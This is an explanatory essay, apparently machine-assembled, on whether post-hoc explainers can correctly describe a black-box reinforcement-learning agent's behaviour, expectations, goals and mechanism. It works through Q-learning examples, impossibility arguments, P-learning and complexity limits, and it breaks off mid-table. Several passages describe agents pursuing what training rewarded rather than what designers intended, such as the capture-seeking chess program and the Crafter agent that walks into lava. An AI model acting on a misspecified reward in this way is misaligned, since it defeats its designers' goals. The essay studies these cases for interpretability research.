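# Can a general post-hoc explainer always give a correct account of a black-box agent's behaviour?

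## What would a correct account of a black-box agent be?

A post-hoc explainer is a procedure that takes a trained artificial agent and produces an account of why the agent acts as it does. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and so affects what happens next, such as a program that plays blackjack, a warehouse robot or the software that steers a car. Many agents learn their behaviour from experience, often with a neural network, and their designers never write down a reason for any particular choice. An agent is a black box if the explainer has no access to its internal workings or cannot interpret them.

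Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that studies these explanations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews over 250 papers and reports that researchers have not agreed on how to classify them. Some methods work only for one type of agent, while model-agnostic methods treat the agent as a black box and rely on its observed behaviour or on a simpler model that imitates it. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) offers a short proof that no model-agnostic method can correctly describe, for every agent, the outcome that the agent is trying to bring about. How far this limit extends to other kinds of account depends on what the account claims and what evidence the explainer has.

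### A robot and a ramp

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using rewards. The standard terms come from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its current situation, and chooses an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, responds with a new state and a number called the reward.

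Suppose a robot with a low battery can go west from its starting square to a weak socket or east onto a slippery ramp. From the ramp, it can go back west to the start or continue east, where it has an equal chance of reaching a strong charger or sliding into a ditch. The robot earns a reward of 2 for reaching the socket, 10 for reaching the charger and 0 for every other move, including one that ends in the ditch. A run ends at the socket, the charger or the ditch.

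The agent's task is to maximise the return, the sum of rewards from now on, in which later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes east twice and lands on the charger collects 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state; "east everywhere" is a policy. The action value Q(s, a), or Q-value, is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Going east on the ramp has the value ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Going east from the start is one step further from the reward, so its value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is more than the 2 from the socket.

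These are the true values. An agent has only estimates, and "action value" from here on means the agent's estimate. Q-learning, a common training method, corrects the estimate after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, α is a step size, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. If α is 0.5 and the estimate for going east on the ramp starts at 0, a first trip to the charger raises the estimate to 5 and a second raises it to 7.5. A slide into the ditch halves the estimate. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

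So the estimates depend on the trips that the training happened to contain. Suppose that a seasoned robot trains on many thousands of trips over the ramp, half of which end in the ditch, with a step size that shrinks as training goes on. A lucky robot trains again and again on a record of only a few trips, none of which ended in the ditch. Their estimates settle at these values:

| State and action | Seasoned robot | Lucky robot |
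|---|---|---|
| Start, east | 4.5 | 9 |
| Start, west | 2 | 2 |
| Ramp, east | 5 | 10 |
| Ramp, west | 4.05 | 8.1 |

Both robots go east from the start and east again on the ramp. They have the same policy.

### Four things an account may claim

A behaviour claim is about what the agent does. For example, "from the start, the robot goes east" is true if the robot does go east from the start. An account that listed the robot's action in every state would be completely correct about its behaviour, though nobody would learn much from it.

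An expectation claim is about what the agent expects to follow from its action. This robot's table holds the number 9 but no representation of a charger, so "expects" refers here to the future outcomes that training used to compute that number. In that sense, the lucky robot expects to reach the charger every time, while the seasoned robot expects to reach it half of the time and end up in the ditch otherwise.

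Suppose an explainer says of the lucky robot, "From the start it goes east, expecting to reach the charger on half of its trips." The claim about behaviour is true, but the claim about expectation is false. An explainer could easily arrive at this account by forward simulation, which means running the trained robot many times and noting where it ends up. The simulation recovers the odds on the real ramp, which differ from the odds in the lucky robot's training. The second reviewer of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* asked Yau, Russell and Hadfield what their explanations added to forward simulation. The point was, as the reviewer suggested, that an agent's implicit model of its environment may be flawed. The reviewer then accepted that one can engineer such mismatches, but wanted more experiments to show that they matter in realistic settings. That is a fair reservation about how often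 the gap occurs, but it doesn't show that the gap doesn't exist.

A goal claim is about what the agent aims for, which reinforcement learning defines as maximising the reward it accumulates. A correct goal claim therefore names what training rewarded, which may differ from what the designer hoped for. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when this loses the game. In the ramp example, suppose a third robot trains on the same trips as the seasoned robot, but with the rewards for the charger and the ditch swapped, so that the ditch earns 10 and the charger 0. Since each outcome occurs on half of the trips, this ditch-seeking robot learns exactly the same action values as the seasoned robot and also goes east.

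A mechanism claim is about the inputs or internal steps that produced the action. Several robots may all go east, with the same expectation and the same goal, but through different mechanisms. One may locate itself by a stripe on the floor and another by the distance to a wall. One may look up a stored number, while another searches through possible routes before each move.

People confuse claims about an agent's mechanism with arguments for its action on the merits. Sreedharan and Kambhampati adopt Langley's distinction between the two in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*. A preference account explains why the chosen action is better than some alternative, and a process account describes how the system chose it. Their example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player's character dies on touching a skull unless he carries a sword. A user asks why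 the agent jumped over the skull, and the explainer answers that moving left requires having a sword or not being next to the skull. That answer is correct about the game, but the agent may compute with pixels and have nothing that corresponds to a skull. Sreedharan and Kambhampati consider post-hoc explanation well suited to preference accounts, and warn that a user who mistakes one for a process account may form false beliefs about how the agent reasons.

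Official definitions do not always separate these four claims. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that defines an accurate explanation as one that reflects the reason for an output "and/or" the system's process. An explainer could meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of events or a single action. That division is useful but independent of the one used here, since an account of a single action can still make any of the four claims.

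An account can be correct only if there is some fact it could get wrong, and facts about an agent's expectations and goals are hard to establish. The third reviewer of the 2020 paper raised this problem and asked whether one could design an agent whose intent is known in advance and compare the explainer's output with that intent. The three robots are hypothetical agents of this kind, because the story includes how they were trained.

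### What the explainer has to go on

An explainer might have access to the agent's observed behaviour, its action values, its full program or network weights (the learned numbers that determine what a network computes), or the record of its training. Casper and colleagues use a similar scale for outside audits of AI systems. Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, which would include action values. White-box access opens the whole system, including the weights. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the like. An auditor may have either the weights or the training record without the other, so access to the record is not simply a level above white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts the source code and the training procedure as part of white-box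 access, but notes that this access typically leaves out the training data.

The two papers also differ on behavioural evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* states that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues object that evaluators cannot try every input, and that their choice of inputs can mislead them. Both points hold, because each observed response is genuine but the responses together are only a sample. When asking what is possible in principle, it is best to assume that the explainer sees the agent's action in every state, so that no failure can be due to too few queries.

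Even with that much behaviour, the explainer cannot tell any of the three robots apart. Action values distinguish the lucky robot, which has a 9 where the others have 4.5, but they are identical for the seasoned and ditch-seeking robots. The full programs of those two are also identical, because each consists of the same table and the same instruction to take the largest entry. Only the training record shows which outcome earned the reward.

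One can object that two robots with the same program cannot want different things, and that the supposed difference in goals is only a difference in their pasts. The explainer would then have missed nothing about the finished agent. This objection is strong for an agent this simple, and it applies equally to expectations if they exist only in the history of the numbers. But someone who asks why the robot heads for the ramp may be asking about that history, especially if they want to fix the training. A larger agent may also have an explicit model of what its actions lead to, and its expectations would then be facts about how it works now. Anyone grading an explainer on what an agent "expects" or "wants" must first settle what those words mean.

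### The two-agents argument

Most of the impossibility results on this subject rest on one argument.

A fixed explainer that receives the same evidence from two agents returns the same account for both. If no single account is correct for both agents, the explainer is wrong about at least one of them.

This proof assumes no limit on the explainer's intelligence or computing power, and it works for any kind of system. The work in proving each particular result is finding the pair. The seasoned and lucky robots are such a pair for an explainer that sees only behaviour and makes expectation claims. If it answers "the charger on half of the trips", it is wrong about the lucky robot, and if it answers "the charger every time", it is wrong about the seasoned one. The proof by Yau, Russell and Hadfield concerns an explainer that also has the action values.

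The second condition, that no single account is correct for both agents, matters as much as the first. The account that the robot "expects to reach the charger at least sometimes" is true of both the seasoned robot and the lucky one. The argument therefore doesn't apply to vague accounts like this, but they leave out what distinguishes the agents.

Choosing an account at random does not eliminate the error. Suppose the explainer returns the account that fits the seasoned robot with probability p and the one that fits the lucky robot with probability q. Since p + q cannot exceed 1, the two error probabilities, 1 − p and 1 − q, add up to at least 1, so at least one robot gets a wrong account at least half of the time. Tossing a fair coin splits the error evenly between the robots but does not reduce the total. If k agents look alike and need k incompatible accounts, at least one agent gets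 a wrong account with probability at least 1 − 1/k.

An explainer can use background knowledge to do better than a coin flip. If only one robot in a hundred trains on a lucky record, an explainer that always gives the seasoned robot's account will be right 99 times in 100. But that accuracy depends on the mix of robots it is used on, and it is still wrong about every robot that trained on a lucky record.

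An explainer could also return every account that fits the evidence. For a robot that goes east, it would answer that the robot expects the charger either half of the time or every time. If the list covers all the possibilities in the class of agents under study, it always contains the true account. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the evidence fixes it uniquely, which here means that the list has one entry. A list with many entries is a correct report on the evidence, but it leaves the user's question open.

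### "Not always" and "never"

The argument shows that if the class of agents contains a suitable pair, every explainer is wrong about at least one agent. An explainer can still be right about some agents. For example, one that ignores its evidence and always answers "the charger on half of the trips" is right about the seasoned robot.

The second reviewer of the 2020 paper read its first theorem as a single counterexample, which shows that a correct post-hoc interpretation is not always possible, and could not see how it implied that one is never possible. Yau, Russell and Hadfield conceded the point. Their abstract had claimed that *general* methods are impossible, and the proof supports that claim when the emphasis is on "general".

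A general explainer is one fixed procedure meant to be correct for every agent in a stated class, so a single pair of lookalikes in that class is enough to make the answer to the title question "no". The same procedure may work well in a smaller class. If every robot in a warehouse trained on the long record with the original rewards, an explainer that only watches a robot go east can correctly report what the robot expects each time. The answer can also be "no" for claims about expectations but "yes" for claims about behaviour on the same evidence.

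The reviewer thought that even the weaker reading casts doubt on the usefulness of this kind of post-hoc explanation. If an explainer is right about most agents and returns a single account each time, someone examining one agent cannot tell from the account whether their agent is one of the exceptions.

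## Can what an agent expected be recovered from its action values?

The lucky robot and the seasoned robot behaved identically, but the value of going east from the start was 9 in the lucky robot's table and 4.5 in the seasoned robot's. An explainer that can read an agent's action values therefore has more information than one that only watches the agent act. Theorem 1 of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* concerns whether those values are enough to work out which outcome the agent expects.

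The agent's action values may not be enough to recover what it expected, because each Q-learning update changes a number in the table without recording which state the change came from. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, a paper on learning in humans and other animals, describes this as a general feature of model-free learning, which learns the worth of actions directly instead of building a predictive model of their consequences. Such learning takes little computation, but it "discards information about the specific outcomes of actions".

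*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the loss with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up is worth 3.26 and going down 3.52. The values are close, although one route gives a single reward at the end and the other gives a reward on each of four moves in a row. Adding up the list of expected rewards gives the action value but, as Towers and colleagues point out, nobody can recover the list from the sum alone. An explainer that also has a map of the drone's world could still reconstruct the list by tracing the route.

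### The theorem and its example

The theorem rules out a correct post-hoc account of the agent's intended outcome whenever a problem has more than one optimal policy. An optimal policy is one that achieves the highest possible return.

The proof uses a small example. An agent starts in state s0, where action a0 leads to s1 and action a1 leads to s2. In either state it makes one last choice, between an action with a reward of 2 and an action with a reward of 1. Nothing is random, the first move gives no reward and there is no discounting. A trained agent will take the better final action in both s1 and s2, so a0 and a1 both have a value of 2.

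The value of a state is the value of the best action in it, so s0 also has a value of 2. One optimal policy achieves that value through s1 and another through s2. An explainer that receives only the value of s0 must return the same account for an agent heading for s1 and one heading for s2, so it will be wrong about one of them. This is the two-agents argument applied to two optimal policies.

### What the proof leaves open

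An explainer with access to action values would normally have the whole table, not just the value of s0. In this example, the table has a 2 for each action in s0, and a 2 and a 1 in each of the later states. Whether the table is enough to recover what the agent expected depends on whether the explainer also knows the dynamics, the rules or odds that determine which state follows each action.

Suppose first that it doesn't. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, gives a method for working out the next state in a deterministic environment, where each action always has the same result. An accurate action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging this gives the value that the next state must have:

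V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r) / γ

The explainer then searches the table for a state with that value. This works if all states have different values. In a small test with precise values, Adamczyk identified the next state correctly for every state and action. If the values of any two states differ by more than δ, the method still works when the error in the values is below δ / (2/γ + 2), which is about 0.24 for γ = 0.9 and δ = 1.

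In the theorem's example, the formula gives a value of 2 for the state that follows a0. Both s1 and s2 have that value, so an explainer that has the whole table and the rewards but not the dynamics cannot tell which of them the agent expected.

Suppose the explainer is given the dynamics and the agent's first action, a0. It can infer that the agent will reach s1 and then take the action that gives a reward of 2. If the agent trained in this environment, it expects the same thing, because a0 always led to s1 in training. If the agent has not yet acted, the explainer also needs the agent's rule for breaking the tie between a0 and a1. An agent that breaks ties at random has no single intended path, so the correct answer would be "s1 or s2, with equal chance".

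The theorem is therefore stronger than its example can support, as Yau, Russell and Hadfield conceded to their second reviewer. But they kept the words "not possible" in the published theorem, and they still call general methods of this kind "impossible" in the abstract.

The other reviewers did not raise this problem. The first reviewer found the proofs easy to follow and apparently correct, and the third thought that the theorem, "though straightforward", might have profound implications for how people should interpret reinforcement-learning agents. The second reviewer summarised the theorem as a result about the whole Q-function, which would be stronger than a result about the value of s0. A stronger result does hold, but it needs a different example.

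### Two learners with the same table

The following example does not come from the literature. In state s, the only action, a, gives no reward and leads at random to s1 or s2. In each of those states, the only action gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Two learners use Q-learning with a step size of 0.5, no discounting and a table of action values that all start at zero.

Each learner first does one run that starts in s1 and one that starts in s2. This raises the values of both states from 0 to 0.5. Each then starts a run in s. The first learner lands in s1 and the second in s2. Since both states have the value 0.5, both learners make the same update:

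Q(s, a) ← 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.5 − 0] = 0.25

The two learners' tables are now identical, but the first learner's 0.25 comes entirely from s1 and the second's entirely from s2. In the sense of "expects" that applied to the robots, the first learner expects s1 and the second expects s2. An explainer with the full table, the rewards, the program and the true odds of reaching each state would have the same evidence about both learners, because only the training record distinguishes them.

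The two learners' tables can also be identical after complete runs. If the learners finish the run in which they were stopped, the first learner's value for s1 and the second learner's value for s2 both rise to 0.75, so the tables differ. One more run, starting from s2 for the first learner and from s1 for the second, makes the tables identical again, with 0.25 for s and 0.75 for each of the other states.

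Longer training does not necessarily help either. Suppose each learner trains repeatedly on its own fixed record. Both records contain the final moves from s1 and s2, but the first learner's record contains only trips from s to s1, and the second's only trips from s to s2. All the values in both tables approach 1, but the learners still have opposite expectations.

The ambiguity shrinks if the learners keep collecting new trips from the real environment and the step size falls in inverse proportion to the number of visits. Every trip from s then has equal weight, and the mix of outcomes behind the action value approaches the true odds. An explainer told that the learners trained this way could report those odds. With a constant step size of 0.5, however, the latest trip always has half of the weight, so the expectation behind the action value keeps swinging between s1 and s2.

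| What the explainer has | The theorem's example | The two learners |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the starting state | Two candidates | Two candidates |
| All action values and the rewards | Two candidates | Two candidates |
| The same, plus the dynamics and the agent's first action | One answer | Two candidates |
| The same, plus the training record | One answer | One answer |

The two learners never have a choice of action, so their problem has only one policy. Ambiguity about expectations can therefore arise without several optimal policies, the condition in Theorem 1. The theorem's example shows that meeting this condition doesn't guarantee ambiguity either, if the explainer has enough other information. In both examples, the ambiguity comes from two states with the same value.

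An explainer could avoid this problem by describing only reward. The statement "It expects the same reward whichever state comes next" is true of both learners. But if s1 were an empty corridor and s2 a crowded one, the user might want to know which one the agent expected, and the statement leaves that out.

### When the numbers do reveal the expectation

The explainer can do better on the ramp if it knows that going east there leads either to the charger, with a reward of 10, or to the ditch, with a reward of 0. If going east led to the charger with probability p in the agent's training, the settled action value is 10p. The seasoned robot's value is 5, so p is ½, and the lucky robot's is 10, so p is 1. The explainer can therefore work out that the lucky robot falsely expects always to reach the charger, without seeing its training record.

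Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, generalise this calculation. They start from the relation that links an action's value to what follows it:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Q-learning adjusts the values while treating the environment as fixed, whereas P-learning, the method of Letcher and colleagues, keeps the agent's values fixed and adjusts a guess about the chances until the two sides of the equation agree. They describe the resulting model of the environment, which fits the agent's values, as one possible version of what the agent believes.

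How often only one model fits depends on the environment. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, a single reward scheme is enough to identify the model for almost all choices of reward, meaning that rewards drawn at random from a continuous range would fail with probability zero. But designers do not draw rewards at random. Letcher and colleagues give the example of a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, where all squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value. Adding a little random noise to the rewards would break these ties, but it has to be added before training, so it cannot help with an agent that is already trained.

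Where outcomes are random, one reward scheme is often not enough to recover what the agent expected, even without ties. Suppose an action can lead to three states worth 0, 1 and 2, and its value is 1. The agent may expect the middle state every time, or it may expect the other two equally often. Changing the middle state's value to 1.1 doesn't help, because an agent that expects the best state 55% of the time and the worst 45% would also give the action a value of 1.1. The three unknown probabilities add up to 1, so the explainer needs two more equations to find them, and one reward scheme provides only one.

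An agent's action values reveal more about what it expected if it was trained on several goals. Suppose the same three states are worth 0, 5 and 1 under a second goal. An agent that expects the middle state then gives the action a value of 5, while one that expects an equal chance of the other two gives it 0.5. Letcher and colleagues prove that if an action can lead to at most N states, N − 1 goals are enough for almost all rewards when the explainer is given those states, and 2N − 1 are enough when it isn't. If an action may lead to any state, their general result requires as many goals as there are states.

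They also prove a much stronger limit than Theorem 1. For any number of states from four upwards, there are environments whose dynamics nobody can identify from the exact action values for a single goal. In these environments, that remains true whichever reward function defines the goal, even given the values for every policy and every discount factor. The explainer doesn't know the dynamics here, but it does in the example of the two learners, so neither example makes the other redundant.

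*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls two models of an environment value equivalent if they give the same updated values for every policy and value function in a chosen set. Either model is enough to compute those values, and the simpler one may be preferable, but finding out which future an agent expects requires telling the models apart.

P-learning works as an explainer only if the explainer knows the rewards and the agent's values have settled. The ditch-seeking robot and the seasoned robot both have a value of 5 for the ramp, so an explainer that assumed the usual rewards would report the right odds for the ditch-seeking robot but attach the 10 to the wrong outcome. The two learners' values had not settled when their runs ended, with 0.25 for s and 0.75 for both of the states that can follow it. No odds of reaching s1 and s2 can produce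 0.25 from these values, so an explainer would have to invent a worthless third outcome that occurs on two trips in three, which neither learner ever experienced. Letcher and colleagues show that a unique fitting model can exist even for values taken from the middle of training, but such a model need not match the experience behind those values.

### Tests on trained agents

P-learning often works with far fewer goals than the theory requires. Letcher and colleagues tried it on versions of FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms. They recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from one goal when moves were deterministic, from four when wind could push the agent off course, and from twenty when the agent could be teleported at random. They also tried it on an agent trained to move the fingertip of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to four target positions. The agent's action values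 were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57 (0 is perfect), but the extracted model's error was 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside that model did nearly as well as possible on unfamiliar tasks, including reaching a particular joint velocity, though the original agent's goals involved only positions.

These scores measure how well the extracted model matches the true environment. An explainer of expectations should instead recover what the agent learned, and the difference matters most when the agent learned something false. A more direct test would train agents on distorted records like the lucky robot's and check whether P-learning recovers the distorted odds.

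In one experiment, Letcher and colleagues trained two agents in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. One agent had goals about position and the other had goals about velocity. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so they shared most of their errors. The agents may both have learned these errors, or the extraction method may have introduced them into both models, and the comparison does not show which.

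Among Reacher agents with networks of different sizes, those with higher returns yielded more accurate models of the dynamics (the rank correlation between return and model error was −0.98). This is encouraging for anyone who wants to extract the dynamics from a capable agent, but it also means the true dynamics would already be a good guess at what such an agent expects. The method would add most for a poor agent, where it is hardest to tell whether an error in the extracted model comes from the agent's expectations or from the extraction.

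Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, take a more modest approach than trying to extract a full model from the agent's value estimates. Their agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and trains under a single reward scheme. A separate network, called the critic, estimates the value of each state. They change one thing in a state, keep everything else fixed and see whether the critic's estimate changes as the rules of the game would suggest.

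For example, the player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues made four versions of each test state, with and without a diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.61% of states, compared with 25% for a random ranking. It did the same for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, in 87.67% of states. In 82.25% of states, nearby water also added more value when the player was thirsty and in poor health than when the player was not.

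This is good evidence that the critic is sensitive to the combination of diamond and pickaxe, rather than adding a separate bonus for each. It is weaker evidence about which future the agent expects, because the critic outputs only a total. Naderi and colleagues attribute the increase to a future diamond because they know the game and chose the ranking in advance. Their method can test an account only after someone has proposed it.

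Naderi and colleagues also used the critic to explain why the agent often walks into lava, which is how it ended 69.0% of 10,000 test games. The game punishes every loss of health but not a death in lava, and few rewards are left to collect by the late game. They conclude that the agent enters the lava because it expects the rest of the game to bring only losses. The critic's estimate was negative just before 71.84% of these deaths, which fits their explanation, but it was zero or positive before the other 28.16%.

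When they added a penalty of 2 for dying, the habit disappeared. The third reviewer of the 2020 paper had asked for this kind of check, in which researchers use an explanation to change what an agent does. But a penalty for death would discourage an agent from entering lava whatever it had expected. The experiment shows that the habit depended on the rewards, and supports the claim about expectations only indirectly.

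### Same table, same future

An explainer that cannot recover an agent's expectations may still predict its actions perfectly. The two learners have the same table and the same rule for choosing from it, so they will act alike in any state. Their tables will also stay identical if they have the same experiences from now on, because a Q-learning update depends only on the current table, the new experience and the step size. This does not hold for a learner that stores its old trips and trains on them again, because those trips can still affect its values.

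For learners that keep no such record, the difference the explainer misses doesn't affect what they will do. It matters to someone who wants to know how their action values came about, such as a designer who has to find out whether an agent's training ever included the crowded corridor.

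## Why does an exact but trivial description always exist?

A full list of what the two learners do in each state would be correct for both, even though they expect different outcomes. When Yau, Russell and Hadfield narrowed their claim, they added that every agent has a trivial explainer that describes its behaviour exactly and describes no other agent. This could mean many explainers, each suited to one agent, or a single explainer that works for every agent.

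### Printers and copiers

An explainer could print "start: east; ramp: east" whatever agent it receives. This printer is exactly right about the seasoned robot and wrong about any robot that goes west to the socket. It is also right about the lucky robot and the ditch-seeking robot, which have the same policy as the seasoned one, so the claim that it describes no other agent needs a small correction. A printer like this exists for every possible policy, so for every agent there is an explainer that describes its behaviour exactly. The bigger difficulty is that nobody with an unfamiliar agent can use this, because they would already have to know the agent's policy to pick the right printer.

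An explainer can return an exact copy of the agent's program or of the full table of its actions. This one fixed procedure correctly describes the behaviour of every agent. So a general post-hoc explainer can always be correct if it has full access to the agent, makes claims only about behaviour, and can give accounts the same length as the program or table.

The copier doesn't help with expectations or goals, because it returns identical accounts for the two learners, and identical accounts for the seasoned and ditch-seeking robots. A printer could output the right expectation for one agent, but we would need to know what the agent expects to choose that printer.

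The copier also needs the whole program or the whole table. If an agent has a finite number of states, no memory and no randomness, one observation in each state is enough to fill in the table. If such an agent has six actions and the explainer has missed one state, six policies fit the evidence. If it has missed ten, about 60 million do. When an agent acts randomly, no finite number of observations can show for certain whether it goes east 50% or 50.01% of the time. An agent with a memory might behave one way for a million trips and then change. The program settles all these cases because it also determines the actions that nobody has observed yet.

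### How long an exact account has to be

In Taxi, a standard test problem that Yau, Russell and Hadfield also used, an agent drives around a grid of 25 squares to pick up and drop off a passenger. The passenger may be at one of four stands or in the taxi, and the destination is one of the four stands, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The agent has six actions (moving in each of four directions, picking up and dropping off), so it has 6⁵⁰⁰ possible deterministic policies, a number with 390 digits.

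Naming one of these policies takes log₂(6⁵⁰⁰) ≈ 1,292 bits, which is about as much information as 160 characters of plain text. No cleverly designed language can get round this for every policy. The number of different accounts with at most k bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

The same account cannot completely and correctly describe two different policies. Some Taxi policies therefore need at least 1,292 bits, and fewer than one Taxi policy in 700,000 has an exact account of 1,272 bits or fewer.

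But trained agents are not typical of all possible policies. A good Taxi agent takes a shortest route to the passenger, picks him up, takes a shortest route to the destination and drops him off. With a map of the walls and a way of breaking ties, this rule gives the action in every state that matters. In Taxi, the rule may be no shorter than the table because the table is so small. On an open 100 by 100 grid, the rule would hardly change, but the table would take about 517,000 bits.

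Irregular behaviour makes the account longer again. If an agent follows the rule in all but ten of the 500 states, an exact account must also list those ten states and what the agent does in each, which takes about 91 bits. An exact account of an agent that had learned thousands of unrelated habits would need thousands of such entries, however it was worded.

### Explanations simpler than the agent

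Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who advocates using models that people can understand directly, argued in 2019 that if an explanation were completely faithful to what a model computes, it would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. "Equal" here must mean that the two give the same outputs, since they may look very different. For example, if a neural network with ten million weights sent a robot east in every state, "east everywhere" would be an exact account of its behaviour and could replace the network.

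So the length of the agent's own program is a poor guide to how long an exact account must be. Kolmogorov complexity is a better guide. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, or computes a given function, on a chosen general-purpose computer. An object's Kolmogorov complexity cannot be much greater than the object's length because, as *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) notes, a program can always just print the object and stop. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so someone who has failed to find a short exact account often cannot tell whether one exists.

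Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to study how wrong a simple explanation must be. He treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function that approximates it. An explanation counts as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is below some threshold. His results therefore apply to behaviour claims, not to claims about an agent's expectations or goals.

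His Complexity Gap Theorem states that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition of complexity, because if the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, and the model would be just as simple. The theorem does not establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or which ones. For the Taxi agent with ten exceptions, the shortest-route rule is a simpler explanation that is right in 98% of states.

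Rao also puts a lower limit on the largest error of a simpler explanation, equal to the smallest gap between a correct output and a different one. If each wrong action counts as an error of 1 and each right action as 0, the limit is 1, which adds nothing to the fact that the explanation is wrong somewhere. If the output is a steering angle, two different angles can be arbitrarily close, so the limit is zero.

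A stronger result holds for functions with no pattern. Suppose a function answers yes or no to each of 512 inputs, and a coin toss decides each answer. The chance that a given explanation matches at least three quarters of the answers is at most e⁻⁶⁴, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁷. There are only about 10²⁵ explanations of 82 bits or fewer, so the chance that even one of them matches that many answers is below 1 in 600.

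Rao claims that the same limit holds for explanations almost as long as the full table of answers. The proof doesn't support this, because it multiplies the number of explanations by the chance that each one succeeds, and the product exceeds 1 once explanations are longer than about 18% of the table. The claim is also false. An explanation could list the first 384 answers and give "no" for the other 128 inputs. It would be about three quarters as long as the table and wrong on about 64 of the 512 inputs, or an eighth. The fractions are the same for larger tables, and the extra instruction takes up a negligible share of the length.

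For functions whose output changes gradually, Rao's method divides the space of inputs into cells and records one output for each cell. Suppose that every input lies between 0 and 1, that the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and that the explanation may be off by 0.1. With two inputs, 64 cells are enough, but with ten inputs the method needs about 1.1 trillion. Another method might give a shorter explanation. Rao also states a lower limit on the error that is meant to apply to every function of this kind, but it fails for a function that always outputs the same number, because a single number describes that function exactly.

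Rao concludes from these results that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret and negligible error all at once. The theorems support part of this. If the shortest exact account of an agent is too long for a person to take in, any account short enough to take in will be wrong about some input. But the proof also assumes that the error grows as the agent becomes more complex. This doesn't follow, because the lower limit on the largest error doesn't depend on how much more complex the agent is. An agent with millions of states could follow a simple rule in 99.9% of them and act without any pattern in the rest. Its full description would be very long, but a short account of the rule would rarely be wrong.

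The trilemma also assumes that a program's length measures how hard it is to understand. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation is short and exact, but nobody could use it to work out the next move by hand. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, which may matter most to someone trying to follow the program.

### Exact accounts of part of the behaviour

Rudin's argument and the Complexity Gap Theorem both concern accounts that must agree with the model on every possible input. An account that covers fewer inputs can be shorter and still be correct about all the inputs it covers.

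In 100 of the 500 Taxi states, the passenger is already at his destination. The agent never has to act in these states, because no run starts in one and a run ends as soon as the passenger gets out at the right stand. Leaving them out reduces the table from 1,292 bits to about 1,034. The shorter table is exact for every decision the agent will ever make, although the agent's program may well differ from it in the other 100 states. The shorter table is therefore a counterexample to one of Rao's lemmas, according to which any explanation simpler than the model has some error, even when error is averaged only over the inputs that occur.

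Other results in the same paper point towards this reply. If a model's inputs consist of 1,000 numbers but real cases vary in only about ten independent ways, the number of cells in Rao's method grows with the tenth power of the required precision instead of the thousandth. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter article about Rao's paper, observes that a simple explanation could match a diagnostic model on every realistic retinal scan and differ only on combinations of measurements that no eye can produce. It adds that the match may disappear if the clinic gets new patients or a new sensor, or if someone deliberately feeds the model strange inputs.

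An account can also be both short and exact if it answers a narrower question. "Does the taxi ever drop the passenger at the wrong stand?" has a yes-or-no answer, which can be exactly right however complicated the agent's routes are. A user with a particular worry often needs only that answer, though finding it may take a lot of work because the explainer might have to check every route.

### Empty accounts of goals

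An exact but trivial description can also look like an account of an agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study how to infer people's preferences from their behaviour in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. People make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to work out how they choose as well as what they value. Someone who starts a paper a month early and still misses the deadline may have wanted to miss it, but more likely misjudged how long the work would take.

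Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person by two parts. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each state, and a planner p turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill and all of their biases. An observer who knows the policy π looks for a pair that satisfies

p(R) = π

Many pairs do. For the seasoned robot, a sensible pair consists of the rewards it trained on and a planner that tries to maximise the return. These three pairs produce the same behaviour:

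| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
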